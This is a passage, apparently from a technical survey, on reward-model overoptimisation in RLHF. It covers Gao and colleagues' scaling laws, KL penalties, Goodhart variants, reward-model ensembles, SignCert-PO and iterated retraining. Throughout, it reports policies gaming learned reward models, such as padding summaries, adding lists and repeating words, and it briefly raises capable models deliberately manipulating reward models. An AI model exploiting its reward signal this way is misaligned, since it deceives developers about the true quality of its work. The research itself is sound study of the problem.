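Larger proxies gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's size. For PPO, the same α worked for every proxy, and β fell as the proxies grew. This regularity is the paper's most useful result, because someone who has measured the coefficients for a few small proxies can estimate the peak gold score for a larger one.

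Predicting where PPO should stop is more sensitive to error, because β is inside an exponential. In the invented example, raising β from 0.20 to 0.25 moves the peak from 55 nats to 16 and lowers its height from 1.48 to 1.01. A modest error in estimating β could therefore lead someone to train far too long or stop much too early.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 12-million-parameter proxy on different numbers of comparisons, and for best-of-n they tried every combination of proxy size and dataset size. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but α and β did not follow a clean trend with dataset size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* later examined how these coefficients depend on data.

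With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. Even at 2,000, their average loss across sizes was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing, and the policies optimised against them gained little gold score.

These proxies may not have trained for long enough. To check, the researchers compared two ways of giving a proxy four times as much training.

| Training data | Passes through the data | Loss on held-out comparisons |
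|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.655 |

Training repeatedly on the same 2,000 comparisons hardly improved the loss and left the gold score unchanged, while adding new comparisons helped a lot. So the proxies lacked information rather than training steps.

Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as small ones to pass this threshold. Gao and colleagues doubted this result because it contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, and they thought it might be an artefact of their setup.

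They also suspected that a proxy's loss on held-out comparisons might alone determine how well it withstands optimisation. A small proxy trained on plenty of data would then hold up as well as a large one trained on little data with the same loss, and developers could compare reward models without optimising anything against them. The best-of-1,000 gold scores gave only weak support for this hypothesis.

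Policy size mattered much less than proxy size. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

### Comparing PPO with best-of-n

At the same KL divergence, PPO usually achieved a lower gold score than best-of-n, and its score peaked at a higher divergence. Best-of-n draws all its samples from the starting policy, whereas each PPO step starts from the policy produced by the previous step. Without a KL penalty, PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d, the square root of the divergence, grew at a roughly steady rate.

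Best-of-n comes close to the largest gain possible for its KL divergence. If the gold scores were normally distributed, picking the best of 1,000 responses by the gold score itself would raise the average by 3.24 standard deviations, compared with a theoretical maximum of 3.44 at the same KL divergence.

But KL divergence includes every change to the policy, whether or not it affects quality. Suppose the starting policy opens one response in a thousand with "Good question", and PPO happens to produce a policy that always does. This alone puts the new policy 6.9 nats from the start, further than best-of-1,000, even if the responses are otherwise no better or worse. A targeted change can also alter a policy's behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. A PPO policy at 20 nats may therefore have optimised the proxy less than best-of-n would at 6.

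Gao and colleagues said in an online discussion of the paper that they used KL mainly because earlier work had. KL worked well for a single method, giving clean trends and consistent peaks.

The methods can also be compared by proxy score, which both optimise. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike, although PPO initially needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score and eventually peaked at a higher gold score. PPO therefore isn't a worse optimiser just because it uses more KL. As OpenAI put it earlier in 2022, "not all nats are equal": best-of-n gains more per nat when the KL budget is small, but needs far more computation than reinforcement learning when the budget is large.

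### What the KL penalty did

Gao and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty reduces overoptimisation by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size and varying the penalty's weight.

The curves of gold score against KL divergence overlapped. A run with a heavier penalty settled at a smaller KL divergence, but its gold score there was the same as an unpenalised run's at the same KL. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

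The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not the gold score. This widened the gap between the two, so the researchers left the penalty out of their other PPO experiments. Bai and colleagues had already suspected that their own small penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

Penalised and early-stopped policies get similar gold scores but different proxy scores, so they must be producing different responses. A penalised run takes many more steps to reach the same KL, and in the online discussion Gao and colleagues guessed that the extra steps caused the difference, perhaps by exploiting the proxy further.

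A reader pointed out that the equivalence can't hold for every proxy. A large enough proxy with enough data would give nearly the same scores as the gold model, so a penalty that raised the proxy score at a given KL would have to raise the gold score too.

Gao and colleagues were less confident in this result than in the rest of the paper. They had seen it again in other environments, but not with some other hyperparameters (the settings of the training algorithm). PPO's own limit on each update also slows the policy's drift from its starting point, even without an explicit penalty. They did not know why this indirect limit seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty.

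Researchers still disagree about the penalty. A 2025 textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance, but Gao and colleagues did not find this effect. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues against the penalty because a policy that has to stay near its starting point is still optimising the same flawed proxy. It also lists recent large training runs that omitted the penalty. The clearest cases used rule-based rewards, such as checks of a final answer, which leave less to exploit than a learned reward model.

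A KL limit applies equally to every kind of change in the policy, so it has to be tight enough to guard against the most dangerous kind. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tests a method meant to keep the policy to the kinds of response that the reward model saw in training, however far these are from the starting policy. With this method, the gold score kept rising at KL divergences where policies with an ordinary KL penalty had already begun to overoptimise.

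Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest that policies exploit narrow spikes in the proxy score, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. They added a term to the training objective to steer the policy towards flatter regions. In their RLHF experiments, this did better than the KL penalty, as judged by a GPT model. So the early-stopping result may apply more to penalties on distance than to restraints on the policy in general.

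### Which form of Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues tried to match α and β to different causes of overoptimisation. They used a taxonomy from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, which has four categories:

- **Regressional:** selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's noise.
- **Extremal:** selection leads to unusual cases, in which the relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. For instance, wind speed is related to height in one way near the ground and in another way higher up.
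- **Causal:** somebody changes the measure in a way that does nothing for the goal, like a teacher who alters pupils' test scores.
- **Adversarial:** another agent exploits the measure for its own ends. In a story about colonial India, the authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

In the regressional form, the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z. If both are normally distributed, the expected gold score of a response with proxy score p is

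E[X | X + Z = p] = E[X] + (p − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of X from the proxy score, X + Z. It equals the covariance of X with X + Z, divided by the variance of X + Z. Because the noise is independent of X, the covariance is Var(X). If X and Z are normal, the expected gold score at each proxy score lies exactly on this line. If the gold scores have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25, the slope is 1/1.25 = 0.8. A response that scores 3 points above average on the proxy then has an expected gold score 2.4 points above average, and one that scores 6 points above has an expected gold score 4.8 points above.

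The slope is positive because variances are positive, so this kind of noise can't make the gold curve turn down. Gao and colleagues proved that nearly the same formula holds if the noise has some other distribution but stays within a narrow range. Since their gold curves did turn down, either the noise was of another kind or something else caused the downturn.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that the effect of other kinds of independent noise depends on how often the noise takes extreme values. If the noise is light-tailed, like the normal distribution, true quality keeps rising as the KL penalty weakens, provided quality has no upper limit. If it is heavy-tailed, extreme errors are common enough that a response with an enormous proxy score most likely has an enormous error and ordinary quality. As the proxy score required for selection rises, the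 average quality of the selected responses then returns to where it started. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) has a similar result, in which sufficiently heavy-tailed noise makes the proxy and the goal negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores.

Heavy-tailed noise could therefore explain a rise and fall in quality. But as long as the noise is independent of quality, best-of-n can't reduce the average quality below its starting level, because better responses tend to get higher proxy scores and so are at least as likely to be selected as worse ones. Average quality can fall below its starting level only if the proxy overrates bad responses in particular.

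The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested also looked light-tailed. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with a small reward model based on Pythia, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Both sets of scores were approximately normal, though Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for the sequences Starling would score highest. If a policy used the best one they found in 1% of its responses, it would move 13 nats from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. These results make heavy-tailed noise a less likely explanation for the downturn, although Gao and colleagues used different proxies in their experiments.

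The remaining errors depend on the response. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn, and hence most of β, to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. On this reading, β falls with proxy size because larger reward models more accurately score responses unlike those in their training data.

They linked α to the regressional form. If the proxy score rises by 1.2 points per unit of d and α is 1, then a sixth of the apparent improvement is noise. This estimate is rough because the proxy score doesn't quite follow a straight line. They expected the causal form to look much the same in their data. For example, if informative answers tend to be long, a proxy may learn to reward length, and selecting for length then makes answers longer without making them more informative.

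The division between α and β is a suggestion that the experiments did not test. When a reader objected that the effects need not separate so neatly, Gao and colleagues agreed that only noise of the kind in their formula can be cleanly separated and that the rest is "a bit blurry". The 2023 conference version of the paper keeps the interpretation of α but omits the interpretation of β.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, in which a model deliberately manipulates the reward model, because the models of 2022 were not capable enough to do this. They warned that their formulas might fail for models that are.

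Optimising against an imperfect proxy does not always make true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes other patterns from a 2025 analysis of methods that select among a model's responses. True quality may improve throughout, decline from the first step, or decline and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the responses that optimisation favours. Gao and colleagues' proxies all learned from the starting policy's responses and were right about them more often than not, so it makes sense that light optimisation helped.

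## Ensembles of reward models and noisy labels

Gao and colleagues trained each policy against a single proxy, and their labels contained no noise. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a 2023 paper by researchers at Cambridge and University College London, repeats the gold-model experiment with openly available models, but with a quarter of the labels flipped and policies trained against five reward models at once. If each reward model makes different mistakes, a response that exploits one model's mistake should score badly with the others.

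The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. It wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the better one. The gold model came from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for RLHF research that also provides simulated annotators. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and most of the published curves are for the 44-million-parameter ones.

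### Why flip a quarter of the labels?

The researchers chose 25% label noise because human annotators typically agree on only 60% to 75% of comparisons. The noise also made overoptimisation easier to see. With clean labels, they found it hard to observe at the values of n they could feasibly run in best-of-n sampling.

With clean labels, a reward model's training loss keeps falling as the gap between the winner's score and the loser's grows. But if a quarter of the labels are flipped, the best possible prediction is that the better response wins with probability 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a score gap of log 3, or about 1.1, however much better the response is. A small reward model may also memorise some of the flipped labels.

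Random flips match the amount of human disagreement better than its pattern. People disagree most about close pairs, but random flips are equally likely to affect close and obvious ones. Human errors can also favour one kind of response, which random flips don't do. For example, Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

### Three ways to combine five scores

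The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons, including the same flipped ones. Only the random seed differed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. The researchers tried three rules for combining the members' scores R₁ to R₅ into one reward:

- the mean, R̄
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the five scores
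- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, R̄ − λ · (1/5) Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)², where the sum divided by five is the variance of the scores and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose response A has a true quality of 1.0 and response B has a true quality of 0.5, but one member badly overrates B.

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
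| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Four of the five members score A higher, but B has the higher mean because the fifth member's error is so large. The other two rules choose A, though the one with a penalty does so only if the penalty is heavy enough. With λ = 0.1, B would still score higher, by 1.004 to 0.998. The minimum has no weight to tune, but a single member that underrates a good response is enough to rule that response out.

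### Results with the gold model

For best-of-n, the researchers drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which gives a KL divergence of 8.4 nats by the usual formula. Doing this for 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours. The gold score never began to fall as n increased under the minimum or the variance penalty, with or without label noise. Under the mean, it began to fall only with noise. At the largest n, the ensembles' gold scores were higher than the average for single reward models, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

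Those percentages depend on where the gold score's zero is, so the win rates are more informative. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter members, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice higher than a single reward model's choice on about 58% of prompts. This was true of all three rules, so the mean's slight overoptimisation barely affected its win rate. With 1.3-billion-parameter members, the win rate was 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance penalty.

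The choice of rule mattered more under PPO. With 7-million-parameter members and noisy labels, policies trained on the mean won only 51% of comparisons with policies trained on a single reward model, while those trained with the variance penalty won 59%. In the 44-million-parameter ensemble, the variance among the members' scores grew to about two and a half times its initial value when a policy trained on the mean, but rose by only about 20% with a variance penalty. Policies trained on the mean were therefore drifting towards responses that some members overrated, which helps to explain their lower win rate.

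With the two cautious rules, a KL penalty weight of only 0.01 removed overoptimisation under PPO with no noticeable loss of gold score. With a single reward model, the researchers needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its final gold score was clearly lower. The ensembles' scores also stayed stable when the researchers extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, and the benefit persisted when they flipped 35% of the labels. Ensembles of four models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth usually helped little.

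It would be hard to predict which individual reward models would be overoptimised. Among five trained on clean labels, the one with the highest loss on held-out comparisons was not overoptimised under best-of-n, while some with lower losses were. This is a small counterexample to Gao and colleagues' suggestion that held-out loss alone might determine how well a reward model withstands optimisation. A developer therefore can't avoid overoptimisation simply by training five reward models and keeping the one with the lowest loss.

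Sample outputs from these small models are less impressive than the curves. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a PPO policy trained on one reward model repeats that the airport "is a major hub for a variety of airlines". The policy trained with the ensemble's variance penalty repeats itself less, but it places Seattle–Tacoma airport about 70 miles east of the city, when the airport is about 14 miles south of downtown.

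### Reward models from different pretraining runs

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) at Google examined how much the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The runs differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, giving 25 reward models for each size and task.

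Two of the three tasks used existing human preference data. TL;DR used Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues, and Helpfulness used assistant dialogues from Bai and colleagues. The third task, XSum/NLI, rewarded summaries of news articles for being consistent with the article.

The reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons but differed much more on responses selected for a high score. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. When one of them picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.2 points above the average summary. Other reward models from the same pretraining run scored that choice 2.0 points above the average, and those from different runs scored it 1.7 points above. Two reward models from the same run picked the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two from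 different runs.

Reward models that share a pretrained model share some of their errors, so their disagreement understates how wrong they are. All five members of the Pythia ensembles shared a pretrained model. The two reward models in Bai and colleagues' split-data experiment did too, which may have made the gap between them too small.

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five from different pretraining runs (pretrain ensembles) and from a single run (finetune ensembles). They first had to deal with the arbitrary zero of reward scores. If one member's scores for a prompt all happen to be far below the others', the minimum is always that member's score and the rest of the ensemble has no effect. The researchers added a small term to the training loss, proportional to

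(r(x, y_preferred) + r(x, y_rejected))²,

which keeps the two scores in each pair centred near zero.

A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same human preferences, scored the results. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which it scored the best-of-n response higher than one from the starting policy. Reward models with 3 billion parameters selected the best-of-n responses, using the mean rule.

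| Task | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The mean was usually the best rule or close to it. More cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on TL;DR.

Reinforcement learning moved the policies further and produced clear overoptimisation. The researchers trained a separate policy at each KL penalty weight. With the 220-million-parameter reward models and the mean rule, the larger model's average scores on TL;DR were:

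| KL penalty weight | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.79 | −0.78 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

Quality rises and then falls in every column as the penalty weakens. With the pretrain ensemble, the decline starts at a weaker penalty and is smaller. When the reward models had 770 million parameters, quality still declined slightly at the weakest penalty with the single model and the finetune ensemble, but not with the pretrain ensemble. At 3 billion parameters, quality did not decline with any of the three.

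That last result depended on which model judged the responses. The researchers had PaLM 2 compare the responses from the 3-billion-parameter runs. PaLM 2 is a general-purpose Google model that was not trained on the preference data. Its judgments showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from their starting point. The T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it probably shared some of the errors that the policies exploited.

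### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the policy's text. On Helpfulness, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data contained lists. After reinforcement learning with the pretrain ensemble, about half of the policy's responses contained lists. On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the post, although the preference data only slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying. On XSum/NLI, the policy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave it fewer chances to contradict the article.

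The ensemble did not prevent any of these changes, because its members all rewarded them. In the earlier example, suppose a third response, C, also has a true quality of 0.5 but all five members score it between 1.4 and 1.6. Its mean is about 1.5, its minimum is 1.4 and its variance is close to zero, so it ranks above A under all three rules. The researchers suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but poorly for responses far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

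Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much averaging helps. Suppose J reward models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between pairs. Then

variance of the averaged error = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

average disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores for a single response, assuming they share a common zero. With five members and independent errors, averaging cuts the error variance to 0.2σ². With a correlation of 0.5 it cuts it only to 0.6σ², and no number of extra members can bring it below 0.5σ². Meanwhile, average disagreement falls from 0.8σ² to 0.4σ². A penalty on disagreement therefore gets weaker as more of the error becomes shared.

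No rule that uses only the ensemble's scores can detect an error that all the members share, because they would give the same scores to a response that deserved them. Detecting a shared error requires outside information, such as human judgements or a check of the final answer.

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This figure may be too low, because the test measured errors against another learned model, and that model's mistakes look like errors shared by the whole ensemble. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, no rule for combining the models' scores picked correct answers detectably more often than taking the mean, although five models did slightly better than one.

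Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, reach a matching conclusion for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They prove that if the errors of an ensemble's reward models are unbiased, a policy optimised against the ensemble approaches the performance of one optimised against the gold model as the ensemble grows. If the reward models share errors, reward hacking persists.

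### Why the two 2023 experiments reached different verdicts

Both teams found that five reward models work better than one, but they differed on whether ensembles could eliminate overoptimisation. Several differences in design made elimination a more likely result in the Pythia experiments.

Random label flips have no consistent direction, so any errors they cause should vary more between ensemble members and partly cancel in an average. Human preferences, by contrast, contain consistent tastes that every member can learn and then exaggerate.

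The gold-model design also hides some failures. If a policy starts writing more lists and the gold model happens to score lists higher, the gold score rises and the change looks like an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues counted the lists directly and used a second judge with different training.

They also trained for 20,000 steps at each penalty weight instead of 3,000. They argued that a policy measured partway through a run may not yet have found the highest reward available at its KL divergence, so it may exploit the reward model less than a fully trained policy would. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

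### Ensembles against a single larger reward model

Reinforcement learning with an ensemble requires keeping several reward models in memory. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) compares three 3-billion-parameter reward models with one of 7 billion to test whether the same memory would be better used for one larger model. On TL;DR, disagreement among the three smaller models did not rise steadily with the gap between proxy and gold rewards, and using five models didn't help.

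Their own method, AdvPO, uses the last layer of a single reward model. It treats a score as uncertain if the response's internal representation is unlike those in the preference data, and trains the policy against a pessimistic version of the layer's weights. In tests with reward models trained on human preferences, GPT-4 and human labellers together preferred AdvPO's summaries on TL;DR 77% of the time and the ensemble's 20%. On Anthropic's dialogues, the split was 43% to 30.5%. The ensemble's members were less than half the size of AdvPO's reward model, so these results don't show how the two methods compare when every model is the same size.

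### Weighting updates by how easily their sign flips

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) tested ensembles again alongside a new method, SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO also needs only one reward model, and unlike AdvPO it doesn't need that model's training data.

They used Dr. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt, with eight per group in this case. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, and the sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. An error that flips the sign therefore makes training reinforce a bad response or suppress a good one.

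SignCert-PO estimates how easily each sign could flip. The reward model's last layer turns a list of numbers describing the response, h, into a score by multiplying it by weights w and adding a constant. The advantage of response j is then w · (hⱼ − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average. Changing the weights by a distance of ε changes the advantage by at most ε‖hⱼ − h̄‖, so the smallest change that can flip the sign is

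Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖,

where Aⱼ is the advantage. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ before updating the policy.

For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and two responses are each a distance of 2 from the group's average. The first has an advantage of 0.6, so its Δ is 0.3 and the method keeps two-thirds of its advantage. The second has an advantage of 0.1, so its Δ is 0.05 and its multiplier is −1, which reverses its update. The researchers set ε for each batch so that a chosen fraction of responses had reversed updates. In the main TL;DR experiment with Pythia, the best fraction was 40%.

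That experiment used a 1-billion-parameter policy and an 8-billion-parameter gold model, Skywork. GPT-4.1 Nano was the gold model for the larger policies in the table. The ensemble had three members and a penalty based on the standard deviation of their scores. The baseline was Dr. GRPO with a single reward model and a KL penalty as its only protection. Each figure is the percentage of responses that the gold model preferred to the dataset's reference response.

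| Task and policy | Starting policy | Baseline | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

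On TL;DR, the ensemble did worse than the baseline with every policy, and with Pythia 1B it did worse than no reinforcement learning. Its members were smaller than the baseline's reward model, following Zhang and colleagues, but that doesn't explain the Pythia 1B result, because an ensemble of three full-size members scored 5.9%. One published summary from the ensemble's policy starts sensibly and then repeats "help help help". The penalised reward must have been high for text like this, which suggests that the members shared the error. On AlpacaFarm's general instructions, the ensemble beat the baseline, but only because its win rate stayed close to the starting policy's.

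The gap between 21.0% and 60.0% also exaggerates how much SignCert-PO improves on ordinary training. The Pythia 1B baseline reached 55.8% at its best point and then overoptimised, so stopping it at the right moment would have recovered most of the difference. SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and stayed near there, which is useful because developers can't see the true peak. But it also needed tuning, because its win rate ranged from 20% to 60% depending on the fraction of updates it reversed. The researchers chose the settings for every method by the gold model's win rate on the evaluation prompts. SignCert-PO collapsed too when the KL penalty was very weak.

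### The same policies under other judges

Skywork both labelled the preference data and judged the results, so the ranking of methods might have depended on its biases. To check, Ono and colleagues had two other models judge the same trained Pythia 1B policies on TL;DR. One of them, Google's Gemma 3, is from a different model family than the policies, the reward models and the gold models.

| Judge | Ensemble | Baseline | SignCert-PO |
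|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B | 6.1 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.5 | 13.3 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | not scored | 28.6 | 78.5 |

The order stayed the same, but the win rates varied widely with the judge. SignCert-PO's summaries beat the human-written references more than half the time with Skywork or GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, but less than half the time with Gemma.

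## Retraining the reward model during optimisation

In the gold-model experiments so far, the proxies learned from the starting policy's responses and then stayed fixed while the policy's responses changed. This is an example of distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on.

Suppose that quality depends only on length, with a response of L hundred words having a quality of 4L − L², which peaks at 200 words, and that the reward model can only fit a straight line. If the starting policy writes responses spread evenly around 100 words, the best line rises by 2 points per hundred words, so a policy trained against it writes longer and longer responses. Once these reach about 300 words, the best line for responses near that length falls by 2 points per hundred words, but the fixed reward model still gives longer responses higher scores.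 Retraining it on comparisons between 300-word responses would correct this, but adding even a million more comparisons from the starting policy would not, because the best line for those responses still rises.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if a reward model isn't flexible enough to represent people's preferences exactly, the best fit to the starting policy's responses is generally not the best fit to a later policy's. Training may therefore miss the best policy, even with unlimited data from the starting policy.

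Developers therefore collect comparisons between the newer policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Bai and colleagues did this weekly at Anthropic, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The original data had contained few high-quality responses. The new comparisons contained many more, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistants to those trained on the original data alone. One concern was that RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, so comparisons between them may cover a narrower range. For Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, developers began with 1.5 million existing comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout. Single-round experiments omit this repeated retraining, although production RLHF is rarely a single pass, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes.

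### A prediction for several rounds

Gao and colleagues used their single-round PPO formula, R(d) = d(α − β log d), to predict what retraining would do. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Each round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the k rounds together give

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the final gold score. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, a policy that travels a total distance of 10 gains 5.4 points in one round or 8.2 points over four. The second round adds 1.4 points, the third 0.8 and the fourth 0.6, so each extra round helps less, even if every retraining works as intended.

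The α term, which Gao and colleagues linked to noise, doesn't change, because each new reward model brings noise of its own.

The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distance, the square root of the KL divergence, adds up across rounds. The second assumption extends the steady growth of distance within a single PPO run to several rounds. Four rounds of 6.25 nats each, a distance of 2.5 per round, would then reach a total distance of 10, which is 100 nats from the starting policy rather than the 25 given by adding the KL divergences.

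The formula must fail if the rounds become short enough. In the example, if the starting policy's gold scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, no policy at a distance of 10 can gain more than 14.1 points, but the gain predicted by the formula exceeds this at about 80 rounds. Gao and colleagues expected such a limit but did not know where it was, and they left the experiment to others.

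### Four rounds with new labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a Pythia policy with 410 million parameters, using the gold model from the Pythia ensemble experiments. In each round, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 AlpacaFarm prompts, and the gold model labelled the better one. The researchers trained a new proxy with 70 million or 160 million parameters on these labels, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran every configuration with eight random seeds, except one that had four.

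A developer who retrains has to decide what to carry over from earlier rounds, and the experiment varied three such choices.

| Choice | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Comparisons for the new reward model | The latest round's only; all rounds' together; a sample from all rounds, the size of one round's data |
| Reward for the policy | The latest reward model; the mean or minimum of all of them; one model with their averaged weights |
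| Where the policy starts | The SFT policy; the last round's final policy; a point between the last round's start and finish |

Most of the improvement came from keeping every comparison and restarting from the SFT policy. After one round of training, the average gold score turned negative beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive there for all three ways of choosing comparisons if the policy restarted from SFT. Keeping every comparison gave the highest scores, and its lead was clearest between 50 and 200 nats.

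These results show that retraining helps both because the new responses come from newer policies and because there is more data. Retraining on only the latest comparisons, or on an equal-sized sample, used no more data than the first round but still did much better. Using all 4,000 comparisons improved results further. The amount of data may matter unusually much here, because each round's 1,000 comparisons are below the threshold of about 2,000 at which Gao and colleagues' proxies began to learn.

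Combining the reward models helped less than combining their data. With 70-million-parameter proxies, neither averaging the scores nor averaging the weights clearly improved on using the latest model alone. At 160 million parameters, taking the mean or the minimum of the scores worked nearly as well as the all-comparisons method by the fourth round.

Whether policies recovered from overoptimisation depended on where they started each round. Policies that continued from the previous round's final policy overoptimised again in round two, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Policies that restarted from SFT, with comparisons sampled the same way, improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the continued policies' failure to a loss of variety in their responses, the problem that had worried Anthropic's researchers. Starting from a point between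 the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady average gains, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

Gains shrank after the third round for most methods, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration. To see where it remained, the researchers rescaled the proxy and gold scores to the same mean and variance, then measured the distance between the two distributions. The distance fell as the policy approached the kind of responses in the latest training data and grew again as it moved past them, with the fastest growth in the first round. This pattern is roughly what distribution shift should produce, but the measure compares only the overall distributions, so a proxy could match the gold model's distribution and still rank individual responses wrongly.

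### Does the prediction hold?

The shrinking gains resemble those the formula predicts, but the experiment doesn't test the formula directly. Gao and colleagues considered splitting the same total distance into shorter rounds, whereas Wolf and colleagues ran every round for the full 6,000 steps, so more rounds meant more training.

The best configuration also breaks both assumptions. Its policy restarts from SFT each round, so distance doesn't accumulate. Its scores rose because later reward models were better, which means the formula's coefficients changed.

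The policies that never restarted are closer to what the formula describes, and they did worst. Their result needn't contradict the formula, which adds up k losses if one round goes so far that its gain is negative. A fairer test would stop each round before the gold score peaked, then compare one, two and four rounds at the same final distance.

### Reweighting old comparisons

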